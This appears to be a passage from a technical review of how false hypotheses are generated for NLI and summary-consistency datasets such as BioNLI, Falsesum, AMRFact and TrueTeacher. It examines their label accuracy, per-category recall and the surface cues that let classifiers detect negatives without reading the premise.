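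In the second set, a random entity from the abstract replaces one of the two molecules. The sentence must again satisfy both constraints, and its BioLinkBERT representation must have a similarity below 0.9 to that of the real conclusion.

The third set bans the original molecules from appearing in the output in their original roles. A sentence can meet this requirement by putting a molecule in the other role, by being about something else, or by mentioning the same molecule without its tag, so this set gives the weakest reason to expect a false sentence.

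The three sets together contain 790 negatives. Bastan and colleagues report one combined result for them, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, swapped roles are harder for a classifier than random entities.

Their printed examples suggest that the constraints only loosely determine whether a hypothesis is true. The yeast abstract in the first section has a true conclusion that tags uracil as the regulator and the proton as the regulated entity. The model's version swaps these tags, as the first set of constraints requires, and says that a proton gradient helps uracil leave. This claim is false because the experimenters had denied it, not because the tags were swapped.

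In the barley example, the swap produced a true sentence. The constraints required ABA as the regulator and pH as the regulated entity, and the model wrote that the ABA-induced increase in pH precedes the expression of the gene RAB-16. The abstract reports this in nearly the same words. As the previous section noted, the original tags reversed the direction stated in the conclusion, so swapping them restored the direction the experimenters had found. Bastan and colleagues print the sentence as an example of a negative, although a small expert check suggested that most of their generated negatives are labelled correctly.

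### Falsesum: a gap-filler without the right answer

BioNLI's generator starts from the abstract and writes a whole new sentence. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) instead blanks out parts of a true sentence and trains a model to fill the gaps wrongly. Like FactCC, whose rules the previous section described, it was designed to produce training data for classifiers that detect errors in news summaries.

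No large collection of false summaries existed to train such a model on, so it was trained to write true ones. Withholding information it needed then led it to write false ones. The data were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with their human-written summaries split into single sentences.

First, software extracts "facts" from the article and the summary sentence, each made up of a verb phrase and the phrases attached to it. From "Jo plans to give Alex apples", it would extract the verb phrase "plans to give" and the attached phrases "Jo", "Alex" and "apples". It then drops one attached phrase at random so that the model can't reassemble the original fact. It also reduces the main words to their dictionary form ("plan to give"), so that the model has to learn to fit them into a sentence grammatically. Finally, it puts the pieces from all the facts into two shuffled lists, one of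 verb phrases and one of attached phrases.

Next, the software replaces randomly chosen verb phrases and attached phrases in the summary sentence with numbered gaps. The model, T5-base, receives the two lists, the sentence with gaps and a code word. It is always trained to output the original summary sentence.

The code word sets the kind of error. An intrinsic error combines information from the article wrongly, and an extrinsic error adds information that the article doesn't contain. In training with the intrinsic code, the lists include the correct pieces, so the model learns to fill gaps from the lists. To produce negatives, the software removes the correct pieces from the lists, and the model fills the gaps with wrong ones. For example, a summary saying that two Pennsylvania judges pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

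With the extrinsic code, the correct pieces are missing in training too, so the model learns to make up plausible phrases. For example, it changed "The Alliance is pressing for action at the climate change conference" to "The Alliance is planning to impose limits on emissions." Utama and colleagues also taught the model to add details by stripping adjectives and adverbs from a tenth of the correct pieces, shortening "recently elected prime minister" to "minister", for instance.

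This can produce nonsense. In one sentence, the footballer Luis Suarez "took three minutes to ignite symbolism", because "ignite" and "symbolism" were in the lists. It can also accidentally produce a true sentence. A summary in which cocktail sales had risen by more than 10% in two years became "Cocktails have soared in popularity over the past two years", which the article supports.

Utama and colleagues checked 200 negatives themselves and found that 86% of those generated with the intrinsic code and 81% of those generated with the extrinsic code were inconsistent with the article. The model put its error in the gap 94% of the time with the intrinsic code and 95% with the extrinsic code. It followed the intrinsic code 94% of the time but the extrinsic code only 65%, perhaps because copying a phrase from the lists is easier than inventing one. The label error rates, 14% and 19%, are close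 to the 14% that Naik and colleagues found for their antonym rule, so using a neural generator did not make the labels more reliable.

It made the sentences harder to spot without the article. Utama and colleagues trained hypothesis-only classifiers on three datasets. They also added 100,000 examples from each dataset to MultiNLI, trained a RoBERTa classifier on the mixture and tested it on four collections of machine-written summaries that people had labelled. DocNLI, the third dataset, has long premises and includes negatives made by replacing words and sentences in news summaries.

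| Training data | Hypothesis-only accuracy, RoBERTa (%) | Mean score on four benchmarks when added to MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| FactCC | 82.2 | 69.0 |
| DocNLI | 78.5 | 55.4 |
| None (MultiNLI only) | – | 51.4 |

Guessing would score about 50% in both columns. A classifier that never saw the article could therefore identify many of Falsesum's negatives, though fewer than FactCC's. Part of that 69.4% may come from sentences like the one about Suarez, which a reader can reject as absurd.

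The classifiers trained with Falsesum did best on every benchmark. On the benchmark that Kryściński and colleagues built for FactCC, training with Falsesum gave a score of 83.5%, compared with 73.9% for training with FactCC's own data. The advantage was largest on summaries that copied long stretches of the article. The FactCC-trained classifier tended to label these consistent regardless of their content, a version of the word-overlap shortcut.

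Removing examples with intrinsic errors from the training data lowered performance by 5.0 percentage points, and removing those with extrinsic errors lowered it by 2.2. Training on only the true or only the false version of each summary, instead of both, lowered it by 1.1.

### Editing the meaning and letting a model write the sentence

Filling gaps with a model gives little control over which error results. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AMRFACT*, had GPT-4 sort 1,000 Falsesum negatives by error type and found only five that got the connection between two events wrong, such as their order or which one caused the other. Their own method returns to using a rule to introduce the error, but leaves the wording to a model.

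It uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that turns a sentence into a graph. The nodes are concepts and the links are roles, such as who did something, to whom and when. One piece of software parses a true summary into a graph, a rule changes the graph, and a language model writes a sentence from the result. For example, a summary says that the tennis player Martina Hingis has ended a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2007. Changing one node or link can produce any of these errors:

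- *Predicate:* Hingis began the ban instead of ending it.
- *Entity:* the banned player is Anna Kournikova.
- *Circumstance:* the test was in 2014.
- *Discourse link:* the ban came before the test.
- *Out of article:* the new sentence names something the article never mentions.

The model writes the whole sentence anew, so the edit needn't leave fragments like the stray "(i)" in BioNLI's swapped sentences. Some edits are also hard to make directly in the text. Qiu and colleagues removed the node for "consider" from one graph and got a summary in which Donald Trump says he will fire the special counsel Robert Mueller. GPT-4 rated the coherence of 200 AMRFact and FactCC summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. The AMRFact summaries averaged 3.01 and the FactCC summaries 2.24.

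A rewritten graph can still yield a true sentence, so Qiu and colleagues added a filter. An NLI model estimates the probability that the original summary entails the edited one, and the filter discards the edited summary if this exceeds 0.9. It also discards summaries that fit the article too poorly, as measured by BARTScore. The filter resembles BioNLI's similarity limits, except that it tests for entailment directly and has a lower bound as well as an upper one. However, what counts as a negative then depends on an NLI model that has shortcuts of its own.

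The AMRFact classifier scored 68.2% on summaries from relatively strong summarisers, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 61.1% when trained on the unfiltered data. The filter also raised a classifier trained on FactCC's data from 57.4% to 65.8%, even though it left only 81,270 of about a million examples. Wrong labels and bizarre sentences in rule-made data apparently lower scores substantially. Falsesum, retrained for the comparison, scored 52.6%, or 56.0% with the filter.

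That is well below the 74.2% that Utama and colleagues reported. The benchmarks differ, and the classifiers had to detect errors made by newer summarisers. The change of benchmark also reversed the ranking of Falsesum and FactCC, so results on a single test set are weak evidence that one way of making negatives is better than another.

### Labelling errors that nobody planned

GEN relies on a model's spontaneous errors but identifies them with two crude tests. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a much larger language model to judge whether each summary is consistent with its article.

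TrueTeacher fine-tuned five sizes of T5, from T5-small to the 11-billion-parameter model, to summarise BBC articles, then had all five summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, checked about 1.4 million of these summaries and labelled 475,563 of them inconsistent with their articles. T5-small, the weakest summariser, wrote about 40% of the inconsistent summaries, the largest share. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of T5-small's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest model's. Experts checked 100 labels and agreed with 89.

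The contrast with planned errors is clearest in an article about a Los Angeles firetruck that sank into a waterlogged sinkhole. Falsesum changed "swallowed by sinkhole" to "swallowed by water", which is arguably still true. One of the T5 summarisers wrote that a firefighter had rescued a truck that sank, "causing extensive flooding". In the article, firefighters were there because of flooding, so the summary reverses cause and effect.

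Gekhman and colleagues compared the methods by adding 100,000 examples from each to ANLI, the adversarial dataset from the first section, and training T5-11B on each mixture. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen consistent summary higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so random guessing would get 50. All the synthetic examples came from CNN and Daily Mail articles, so they could test separately on summaries of BBC articles.

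| Data added to ANLI | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Falsesum and TrueTeacher data worked equally well on familiar sources. On BBC summaries, adding Falsesum data made the classifier much worse than adding no data. The classifier had evidently learned something about how Falsesum's false sentences look in articles from the familiar sources, and this did not transfer to BBC summaries.

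Two more experiments separated the effect of the summaries' wording from that of label quality. When FLAN-PaLM relabelled Falsesum's sentences, the average score over all the test sets rose from 80.8 to 85.3. When Gekhman and colleagues corrupted TrueTeacher's labels until they were about as unreliable as Falsesum's, the average fell only from 86.4 to 85.5. Both altered datasets had most of TrueTeacher's advantage over the original Falsesum, so natural errors and accurate labels each helped without the other.

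Filtering helped Qiu and colleagues, but having FLAN-PaLM verify its own labels did not improve the classifier, even though the remaining labels were more accurate. Perhaps the labels were already accurate enough at 89%.

### Asking a large model for a falsehood

Since about 2023, dataset builders have often asked a large model for a false sentence, without special training or decoding. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 rewrote a chatbot's answers to contain unsupported claims, without instructions about what kind. Human readers judged only 5% of the rewritten answers faithful to the source. The mix of errors was also realistic. In 53% of the rewritten answers, the error was an unsupported detail about something already mentioned, close to the 54% among the chatbot's own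 errors. In an older dataset built by altering names and other entities, 68% of the errors were new entities, compared with only 5% of the chatbot's.

*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds a selection step. One prompt produces several false answers, and a second has a model score them, with higher marks for answers that are both more false and more plausible. Only the highest-scoring answer goes into the dataset. This is closer to the everyday meaning of "adversarial" than anything in BioNLI, though the method relies on a model's judgment of plausibility rather than on a classifier's mistakes.

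Prompts for NLI have to keep models from leaving the surface cues that crowdworkers left. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found such cues with hypothesis-only tests on hypotheses that models had written under SNLI's instructions to crowdworkers. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the wording constant across labels. They started from a hypothesis that a premise implies and asked Gemini-Pro, a Google model, to change only the phrases needed for a different label.

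In the example used to illustrate the method, a woman reluctantly complains to her homeowners association about a neighbour's noise. The implied hypothesis is that she thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable for disruptive behaviour. For a neutral hypothesis, the model changed "disruptive behavior" to "parking violations". For a contradiction, it wrote that such neighbours should "not be punished", again using the familiar "not". Finally, Gemini-Pro paraphrased nearly all the hypotheses to reduce any remaining differences between labels. The dataset has 40,000 hypotheses for 10,000 premises.

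In a pilot run for *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, the model marked neutral hypotheses with a different cue, words like "might" and "perhaps". The revised prompt bans such words and asks for a specific action or state for which the premise has no evidence. Another solution is to keep the hypothesis and edit the premise. The prompt in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) tells a model to make the smallest possible edit to the premise that gives the hypothesis a chosen label. The HANS templates work on the same principle.

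The recent dataset most similar to BioNLI is the training set for Med-V1, a pair of small models that check biomedical claims. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled a million PubMed articles for *Med-V1* and had GPT-4o-mini write two claims for each, one that the article may support and one that it may refute. Instead of relying on the intended labels, they used a search system to find the ten most relevant articles for each claim, and three language models voted on whether each article supported or contradicted it. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote a claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than an alternative does, intending it as a true statement about one article. The claim became a negative when the search found another article in which the alternative did better.

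The result is 1.5 million pairs, about a quarter of them contradictions. Three people with biomedical training labelled 100 pairs and settled their disagreements by discussion. When the labels are grouped into support, neutral and contradiction, the models' vote matched the agreed answer for 87 pairs, while the individual annotators' first answers matched it for 73, 75 and 78. Each label depends only on the article paired with the claim, so a claim can be true or false of the wider literature whatever its label.

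## Which negatives fool fine-tuned transformers?

The two encoders that Bastan and colleagues tested on BioNLI caught nearly all the negatives in some categories but little more than half in four others. These four include both kinds of model-generated negatives and two rule-based kinds.

### The experiment

PubMedBERT was pretrained only on biomedical text, and BioLinkBERT builds on it with further pretraining on articles that link to one another. Bastan and colleagues used the 12-layer version of each and trained only the top three layers, leaving the lower nine with their pretrained weights. They tried five learning rates by hand, trained for 20 passes through the data, and kept the version with the highest macro-F1 on the development set.

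The full training set has 16,997 pairs, about half of them negatives, because the software made only one negative from each training abstract. For the test set it made as many as it could from each abstract, which gave 7,126 negatives for 2,000 true hypotheses. The classifiers therefore learned from an even mix and then faced more than three negatives for every true hypothesis. (Bastan and colleagues also tried a smaller training set with a more even spread of categories, but the figures below come from the full one.)

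Each encoder could read at most 512 tokens, including both the premise and the hypothesis. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 435 tokens per English test pair in this dataset, using a different tokenizer. A tokenizer built for biomedical text would probably split the terms into fewer pieces, but some of the longer abstracts probably still ran over the limit. In those cases the software presumably cut off part of the premise, perhaps the part with the evidence. Bastan and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

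### Recall by category

These are the recalls of the classifiers that read both the premise and the hypothesis, sorted by BioLinkBERT's score:

| Negative | Made by | PubMedBERT | BioLinkBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity from outside the premise | rule | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Entity positions swapped | rule | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Entity names swapped | rule | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Verb negated | rule | 0.91 | 0.86 |
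| Number swapped | rule | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Polarity word reversed | rule | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GEN (the model's own mistakes) | language model | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GEN-ND (constrained decoding) | language model | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Another entity from the premise | rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |

BioLinkBERT's average recall is 0.82 on the seven rule-based categories and 0.56 on the two model-generated ones, which supports Bastan and colleagues' conclusion that neural methods produce harder sentences on average. But recall varies widely among the rule-based categories. It averages 0.92 on five of them and about 0.55 on the other two, reversed polarity words and in-text entities. Reversing a polarity word, such as replacing "increase" with "decrease", fooled the classifier about as often as having a language model write a new sentence.

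The 0.50 recall for in-text entities is the least reliable figure in the table. The test set has only 15 of these negatives, and half of 15 is not a whole number, so the count or the recall must be slightly off.

BioLinkBERT's extra pretraining on linked articles made little difference on the hard categories. The model scored slightly better than PubMedBERT on polarity words, slightly worse on GEN-ND, and the same on the others.

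Bastan and colleagues are inconsistent about two of the numbers they highlight. They call the 97% for swapped names an F1 score in the abstract, accuracy in the introduction and recall in the table. Only recall makes sense for a single category, for the reason given in the first section. For negatives from constrained decoding, their introduction gives 55% and the table gives 56%. The 55% is closer to the 55.4% they report as BioLinkBERT's average over all four hard categories, two of which are rule-based.

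Recall also doesn't measure how many mistakes each category contributes. Multiplying each category's miss rate by its size gives a total of about 490 negatives that BioLinkBERT wrongly accepted. Roughly 140 of them have a reversed polarity word and 113 have a negated verb. Only about 54 came from a language model. Most of the missed negatives therefore differ from a true statement by one small edit.

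### Is 56% close to chance?

Bastan and colleagues describe the recall on constrained decoding as barely better than chance. Whether it is depends on how often the classifier also rejects true hypotheses, as the first section explained. They don't report this rate, but it can be estimated from their other figures.

They give BioLinkBERT an F1 of 0.77 on the true hypotheses. Let *A* be the number of true hypotheses that it accepted, out of 2,000, and *M* the number of negatives that it accepted by mistake, about 490. Then:

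F1 = 2*A* / (*A* + *M* + 2,000)

Setting this to 0.77 gives *A* ≈ 1,560. BioLinkBERT therefore rejected about 440 true hypotheses, a false-alarm rate of 22%. The same calculation for PubMedBERT gives 23%. These estimates assume that the F1 covers the whole test set, and rounding in the published figures could move them by a couple of points.

BioLinkBERT's 56% recall on constrained-decoding (GEN-ND) negatives is well above that rate. On a test with equal numbers of true hypotheses and GEN-ND negatives, it would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure would be 64% for in-text entities and 88% for swapped positions. So the classifier distinguishes model-generated negatives from true hypotheses, though not well.

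The overall scores have a problem of their own. Bastan and colleagues report 0.76 for BioLinkBERT on all negatives and a macro-F1 of 0.77, with 0.76 on both measures for PubMedBERT. They label the score on negatives as an F1, but it matches the plain average of the nine recalls:

(0.97 + 0.98 + 0.50 + 0.99 + 0.86 + 0.81 + 0.59 + 0.56 + 0.57) / 9 = 0.76

The same match holds, allowing for rounding, for every classifier in their results. A plain average gives 15 in-text entities the same weight as 2,000 swapped names. If every negative counts equally, BioLinkBERT caught about 93% of them. Its F1 on negatives was about 0.93, and its accuracy on the whole test set was about 90%.

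Bastan and colleagues cite scores in the mid 70s to argue that the task "remains to be solved". A plain average is reasonable if the goal is to do well on every kind of negative, but a reader who mistakes 0.76 for an ordinary F1 will greatly overestimate how many negatives the classifier misses.

### A consistency test that doesn't fit

Bastan and colleagues also grouped each true hypothesis in the development set with all the negatives made from it, then measured how much of each group the classifier got right. They report that it never got a whole group right and reached 70% accuracy in only 30% of groups. They take this as a sign that the models lack robust reasoning.

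This result seems inconsistent with the recall table. On the test set, BioLinkBERT made about 490 errors on negatives and 440 on true hypotheses, or about 930 in all. Even if every error fell in a different group, only about 930 of the 2,000 groups would contain one, so the model must have classified every hypothesis correctly in more than half the groups.

The development set should give a similar result. About 6% of its groups contain only the true hypothesis and the two entity swaps. BioLinkBERT catches these swaps 97% and 98% of the time on the test set, so it usually gets such a group right if it accepts the true hypothesis. It could only have made an error in every group if it did far worse on the development set than on the test set, even though Bastan and colleagues used the development set to choose it.

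The consistency test may have used a different version of the classifier, or a way of scoring the groups that the paper doesn't describe. The idea behind the test is good, since a classifier that understands an abstract should both accept its conclusion and reject the altered copies. But the published result deserves little weight until someone explains the mismatch.

### Fifty errors

Bastan and colleagues also read 50 pairs that BioLinkBERT had misclassified and sorted them by cause:

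| Cause | Share of errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Similar entity names | 26% | The wrong entity has a name like the right one, or shares part of it |
| Confused noun phrases | 20% | A dash between two words changes which entity acts on which |
| Confused mechanisms | 18% | The abstract reports two related experiments on the same entities, and the conclusion concerns only one |
| Unrelated information | 16% | The two entities are in different sentences with a lot of other text between them |
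| Abbreviations | 10% | An entity has its full name in one sentence and a short form elsewhere |
| Several pieces of evidence | 10% | The conclusion follows only from combining separate findings |

A dash can matter, as in the barley abstract's phrase "ABA-induced pH increase", which means that the hormone raises the pH. The phrase has no ordinary subject and verb, so a reader has to work out what caused what.

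Similar names misled the models mainly when a random entity from the abstract replaced the original, either by rule or through constrained decoding. As with entities from outside the premise, a near-synonym could make the label wrong, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been correct answers.

The shares are rough, because 26% of 50 is only 13 errors. The table also has no comparison group. Biomedical abstracts are full of abbreviations and similar names, so the pairs that BioLinkBERT classified correctly may contain just as many. Showing that similar names cause errors would require counting them in both groups.

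The breakdown also mixes negatives that BioLinkBERT accepted with true hypotheses that it rejected. By the estimate above, the rejected true hypotheses made up nearly half of its test errors. Most of the causes in the table could apply equally well to either kind of mistake, and Bastan and colleagues don't separate the two.

### Larger models on the same data

More recent studies have tested much larger models on BioNLI. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, on medical data in 12 languages, including BioNLI's balanced training set. Its accuracy on the English test pairs rose from 61.2% to 90.4%, and the accuracy of a version with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.5%.

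The 90.4% is almost the same as the accuracy estimated above for BioLinkBERT, a far smaller model from 2022, but the two test sets differ. Yang and colleagues started from 6,308 test pairs and removed 1,858 that they judged incomplete, irrelevant to medicine or badly organised. The same review removed only four of the 5,544 training pairs, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Stronger models did worse without training on the dataset. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, includes a sample of BioNLI, apparently 150 pairs judging by the percentages. On the English version, Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.3%, Claude-Opus-4.8 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.3%. The same models scored 91.3%, 89.3% and 85.3% on MedNLI, a set of clinical sentence pairs, even though MedNLI has three labels instead of BioNLI's two.

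The instructions told the models to output a single letter without explanation, which may have hurt them on long abstracts. A score of 79% is also hard to interpret because the share of negatives in the benchmark's sample is not reported. In the 2022 test set, 78% of the pairs are negatives, so a program that always answered "does not follow" would score 78% there.

If small models can overtake much more capable ones after training on BioNLI, the training probably teaches them something specific to the dataset. They might learn the surface traces that the rules leave. They might also learn the labelling convention, which counts a plausible claim as a negative if the abstract doesn't quite support it.

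Neither study reports recall by category, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Model-generated negatives make up only 1.3% of the 2022 test set. On a set with a similar mix, a model could misclassify all of them and still be more than 98% accurate.

### Why some categories might be harder

Bastan and colleagues attribute the ease of detecting swapped entities to the classifier learning where the tags should go, as described earlier. They think outside entities and swapped numbers are easy because the premise exposes the contradiction. Neither of these last two categories is easy for a classifier that sees only the hypothesis.

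Yang and colleagues give what looks like an outside-entity example about plasminogen, the inactive form of a protein that breaks down blood clots. The altered conclusion is that "some AKT-induced remains in the form of an inactive AKT-induced intermediate". The software apparently replaced the protein's name with "AKT-induced", which isn't a noun and doesn't appear in the premise. The sentence still ends with "PLG-i", the abbreviation for the plasminogen intermediate.

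The classifier's recall of 0.81 on swapped numbers could mean that it compares what each number refers to, or only that it notices a wrong unit.

Bastan and colleagues don't explain the result for negated verbs. Their explanation for the four hard categories is that these are the rarest, which is true of the in-text entities and the two model-generated kinds. But polarity words were more common than swapped numbers in the training data and still much harder to catch.

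Their results leave at least four possible explanations for why some categories are hard. One is that these negatives lack the surface cues that cruder edits introduce. If this is the main cause, a classifier that never sees the premise should also struggle with these categories but do well on many of the easy ones.

Alternatively, the classifiers may have had too few examples of the rare categories, in which case more training on them should raise recall. Recall on the model-generated negatives did rise with the balanced training set, but stayed well below recall on swaps.

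Some of the labels may also be wrong. A classifier that accepts a true statement labeled negative, like the barley sentence in the previous section, is marked wrong, which lowers its recall. If such cases are common, recall on generated negatives understates how well the classifier performs.

Finally, these negatives may require the classifier to understand the premise, as the false claim about uracil and the proton gradient does. An encoder that mostly matches names and phrases between the two texts would fail at this.

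The recall table isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because several often apply to the same category. In-text entities, for example, are rare in training, leave few surface traces, may be mislabeled when the names are similar, and can't be rejected without reading the premise.

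## Do model-generated negatives carry fewer surface cues?

Some of BioNLI's negatives may be hard to detect because their wording contains few cues to the label. To measure this, Bastan and colleagues also trained both encoders on the hypotheses alone. Averaged over categories, these classifiers caught about two thirds of the rule-based negatives and about 40% of the model-generated ones. Other datasets show the opposite pattern. When language models wrote a new version of SNLI, a hypothesis-only classifier scored higher on it than on the version people had written.

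### BioNLI without the premise

The first three columns of figures are for BioLinkBERT. The last gives the gain from adding the premise for PubMedBERT.

| Negative | Recall, hypothesis only | Recall, with premise | Gain | Gain, PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity positions swapped | 0.93 | 0.98 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Entity names swapped | 0.91 | 0.97 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Verb negated | 0.82 | 0.86 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
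| Entity from outside the premise | 0.64 | 0.99 | +0.35 | +0.29 |
| Number swapped | 0.54 | 0.81 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| GEN-ND (constrained decoding) | 0.53 | 0.56 | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Polarity word reversed | 0.48 | 0.59 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| GEN (the model's own mistakes) | 0.33 | 0.57 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Another entity from the premise | 0.33 | 0.50 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

These recalls mean little without the rate at which the same classifier rejects true hypotheses. For the hypothesis-only BioLinkBERT, the calculation from the previous section gives a rate of about 12%. Its recalls imply that it accepted about 1,410 negatives, and with an F1 of 0.68 on true hypotheses, it must have accepted about 1,755 of the 2,000 true hypotheses.

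The classifier rejected 53% of the GEN-ND sentences, so their wording contains substantial cues. Without such cues, it would have rejected about 12% of them too. For BioLinkBERT, the cues are about as strong as those from swapped numbers and slightly stronger than those from reversed polarity words. For PubMedBERT, they are weaker than either.

The order of the entity markers can reveal swapped positions but not swapped names, because swapping names leaves the tags in place. The 0.91 on swapped names may come from leftover fragments, like the stray "(i)" after ABA, or from prior knowledge, since an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers may have learned which molecules usually regulate which.

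The regulator and regulated tags may also reveal that some GEN-ND sentences are negatives. In the yeast example, the language model tagged uracil, the subject, as regulated and the proton, later in the sentence, as the regulator. Swapping positions produces the same reversed order. Retraining without the tags would show how much they contribute, but Bastan and colleagues don't report such a test.

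The word "not" is the obvious but imperfect cue for negated verbs. The true conclusions about yeast and barley both contain it, so a classifier that rejected every sentence with "not" would reject many true hypotheses. Clumsy placement of "not", as in "is not correlated with and even precedes", is probably a better cue.

### What the premise adds

The classifiers detect swapped positions, swapped names and negated verbs mostly from cues in the hypothesis. BioLinkBERT gains at most 0.06 in these categories when it also sees the premise. For the swaps, this is partly because its score is already close to the maximum without the premise. For negated verbs, however, adding the premise let it catch less than a quarter of the sentences it had missed.

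By contrast, the classifiers do much better on outside entities and swapped numbers when they have the premise. Simple matching might still be enough to catch outside names, and BioLinkBERT caught nearly all of them once it could check the abstract. Matching is not enough for swapped numbers, because they also come from the abstract. With the abstract, BioLinkBERT caught about 60% of the swapped numbers it had missed without it.

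The encoders still don't solve the other four categories when given the premise. GEN's gain of 0.24 comes from only five more sentences, a rise from 7 to 12 out of 21. GEN-ND's gain of 0.03 is three sentences out of 102, and it disappears once false alarms are counted. On a test with equal numbers of true hypotheses and GEN-ND negatives, BioLinkBERT would be right about 70% of the time without the premise and 67% with it, while PubMedBERT would improve from 64% to 68%. On this evidence, the encoders judge GEN-ND sentences largely by their wording.

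Most of the difficulty gap between rule-based and model-generated negatives remains when the premise is removed, which supports the idea that surface cues account for much of it. Without the premise, BioLinkBERT's average recall was 0.67 on the rule-based categories and 0.43 on the model-generated ones, a gap of 0.24. With the premise, the gap was 0.26. PubMedBERT's gap was 0.29 without the premise and 0.23 with it. The gap isn't strictly between rules and models, though, since reversed polarity words come from a rule and carry about as few cues as GEN-ND sentences.

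### When language models rewrite SNLI

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, which used GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B in place of SNLI's crowdworkers. The models received almost exactly the instructions that Bowman and colleagues had given people. For a third of SNLI's training captions, each model wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, giving 133,629 training pairs per model.

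The researchers checked the labels of 300 pairs from each model. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's own, and with all 100 of the GPT-4 contradictions they sampled. (They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.)

They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers, BERT and Naive Bayes, on each set. Naive Bayes is a simple method that treats a sentence as a collection of separate words. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

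| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes (%) | BERT (%) | BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 86 | 65 |
| Llama-2 70B | 85 | 91 | 70 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 | 88 |

The last column suggests that GPT-4 and the crowdworkers took similar shortcuts. A classifier that had learned only the crowdworkers' cues did better on GPT-4's sentences than on the crowdworkers' own, presumably because GPT-4 used the same cues more consistently.

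Given a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the false hypothesis that two women are swimming in a pool. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier version of the study, "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, or more than one in five. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. SNLI's crowdworkers also often wrote that someone was asleep, but "sleeping", the most common give-away word for their contradictions, occurs only 1,747 times in the matching part of SNLI.

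The other labels had give-away words too. Of Mistral's hypotheses containing the capitalised word "There", 99% were entailed. Every Llama-2 hypothesis containing "Someone" was neutral, and that word also appears in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. Using only the ten most informative words, Naive Bayes was more than 60% accurate on each model's set, but barely better than guessing on SNLI.

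The study's design probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers used a single prompt and asked about each caption separately, so a model had no record of its earlier answers, even after using the swimming pool thousands of times. SNLI's sentences came from many crowdworkers, who had been told not to reuse them.

### Written to order or written under constraints

The studies gave their models different tasks. A model asked for a definitely false caption can use any falsehood, and one stock activity contradicts most photographs. BioNLI's generator was instead trained on experts' examples to write true conclusions. Its false conclusions are either mistakes or the result of constraints on which molecules to mention. Those molecules come from the expert's conclusion and the abstract, so they vary between abstracts, and no single phrase could work for thousands of negatives.

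The classifiers also had very different amounts of model-generated text from which to learn the cues. In the rewritten SNLI, every training hypothesis came from the model in question, whereas only 712 of the 16,997 pairs in BioNLI's full training set are model-generated negatives. Hypothesis-only recall may be low partly because the classifier saw too few of these sentences to learn what they have in common.

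BioNLI's design also creates a risk that the rewritten SNLI avoids. In BioNLI, scientists wrote the true hypotheses and a model wrote some of the false ones, so any difference between human and machine style predicts the label. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how much such differences reveal in other datasets. They reduced each answer or hypothesis to six numbers:

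- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

They then trained a linear classifier on these numbers and measured its ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.591 on SNLI and 0.641 on MultiNLI, which both have human-written hypotheses. On HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with model-written false ones, it scored 0.973. The false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. *Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on detecting errors by language models, had already rejected HaluEval QA as a test set for this reason.

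The closest parallel to BioNLI is MedHallu, which pairs the conclusion of a biomedical abstract with a false answer written by a language model. The six numbers gave 0.821 on MedHallu and length alone gave 0.710, so the two kinds of answer must also differ in other ways. In a dataset of questions about company filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) also found that false answers were longer, averaging 76.5 words compared with 35.0 for faithful ones.

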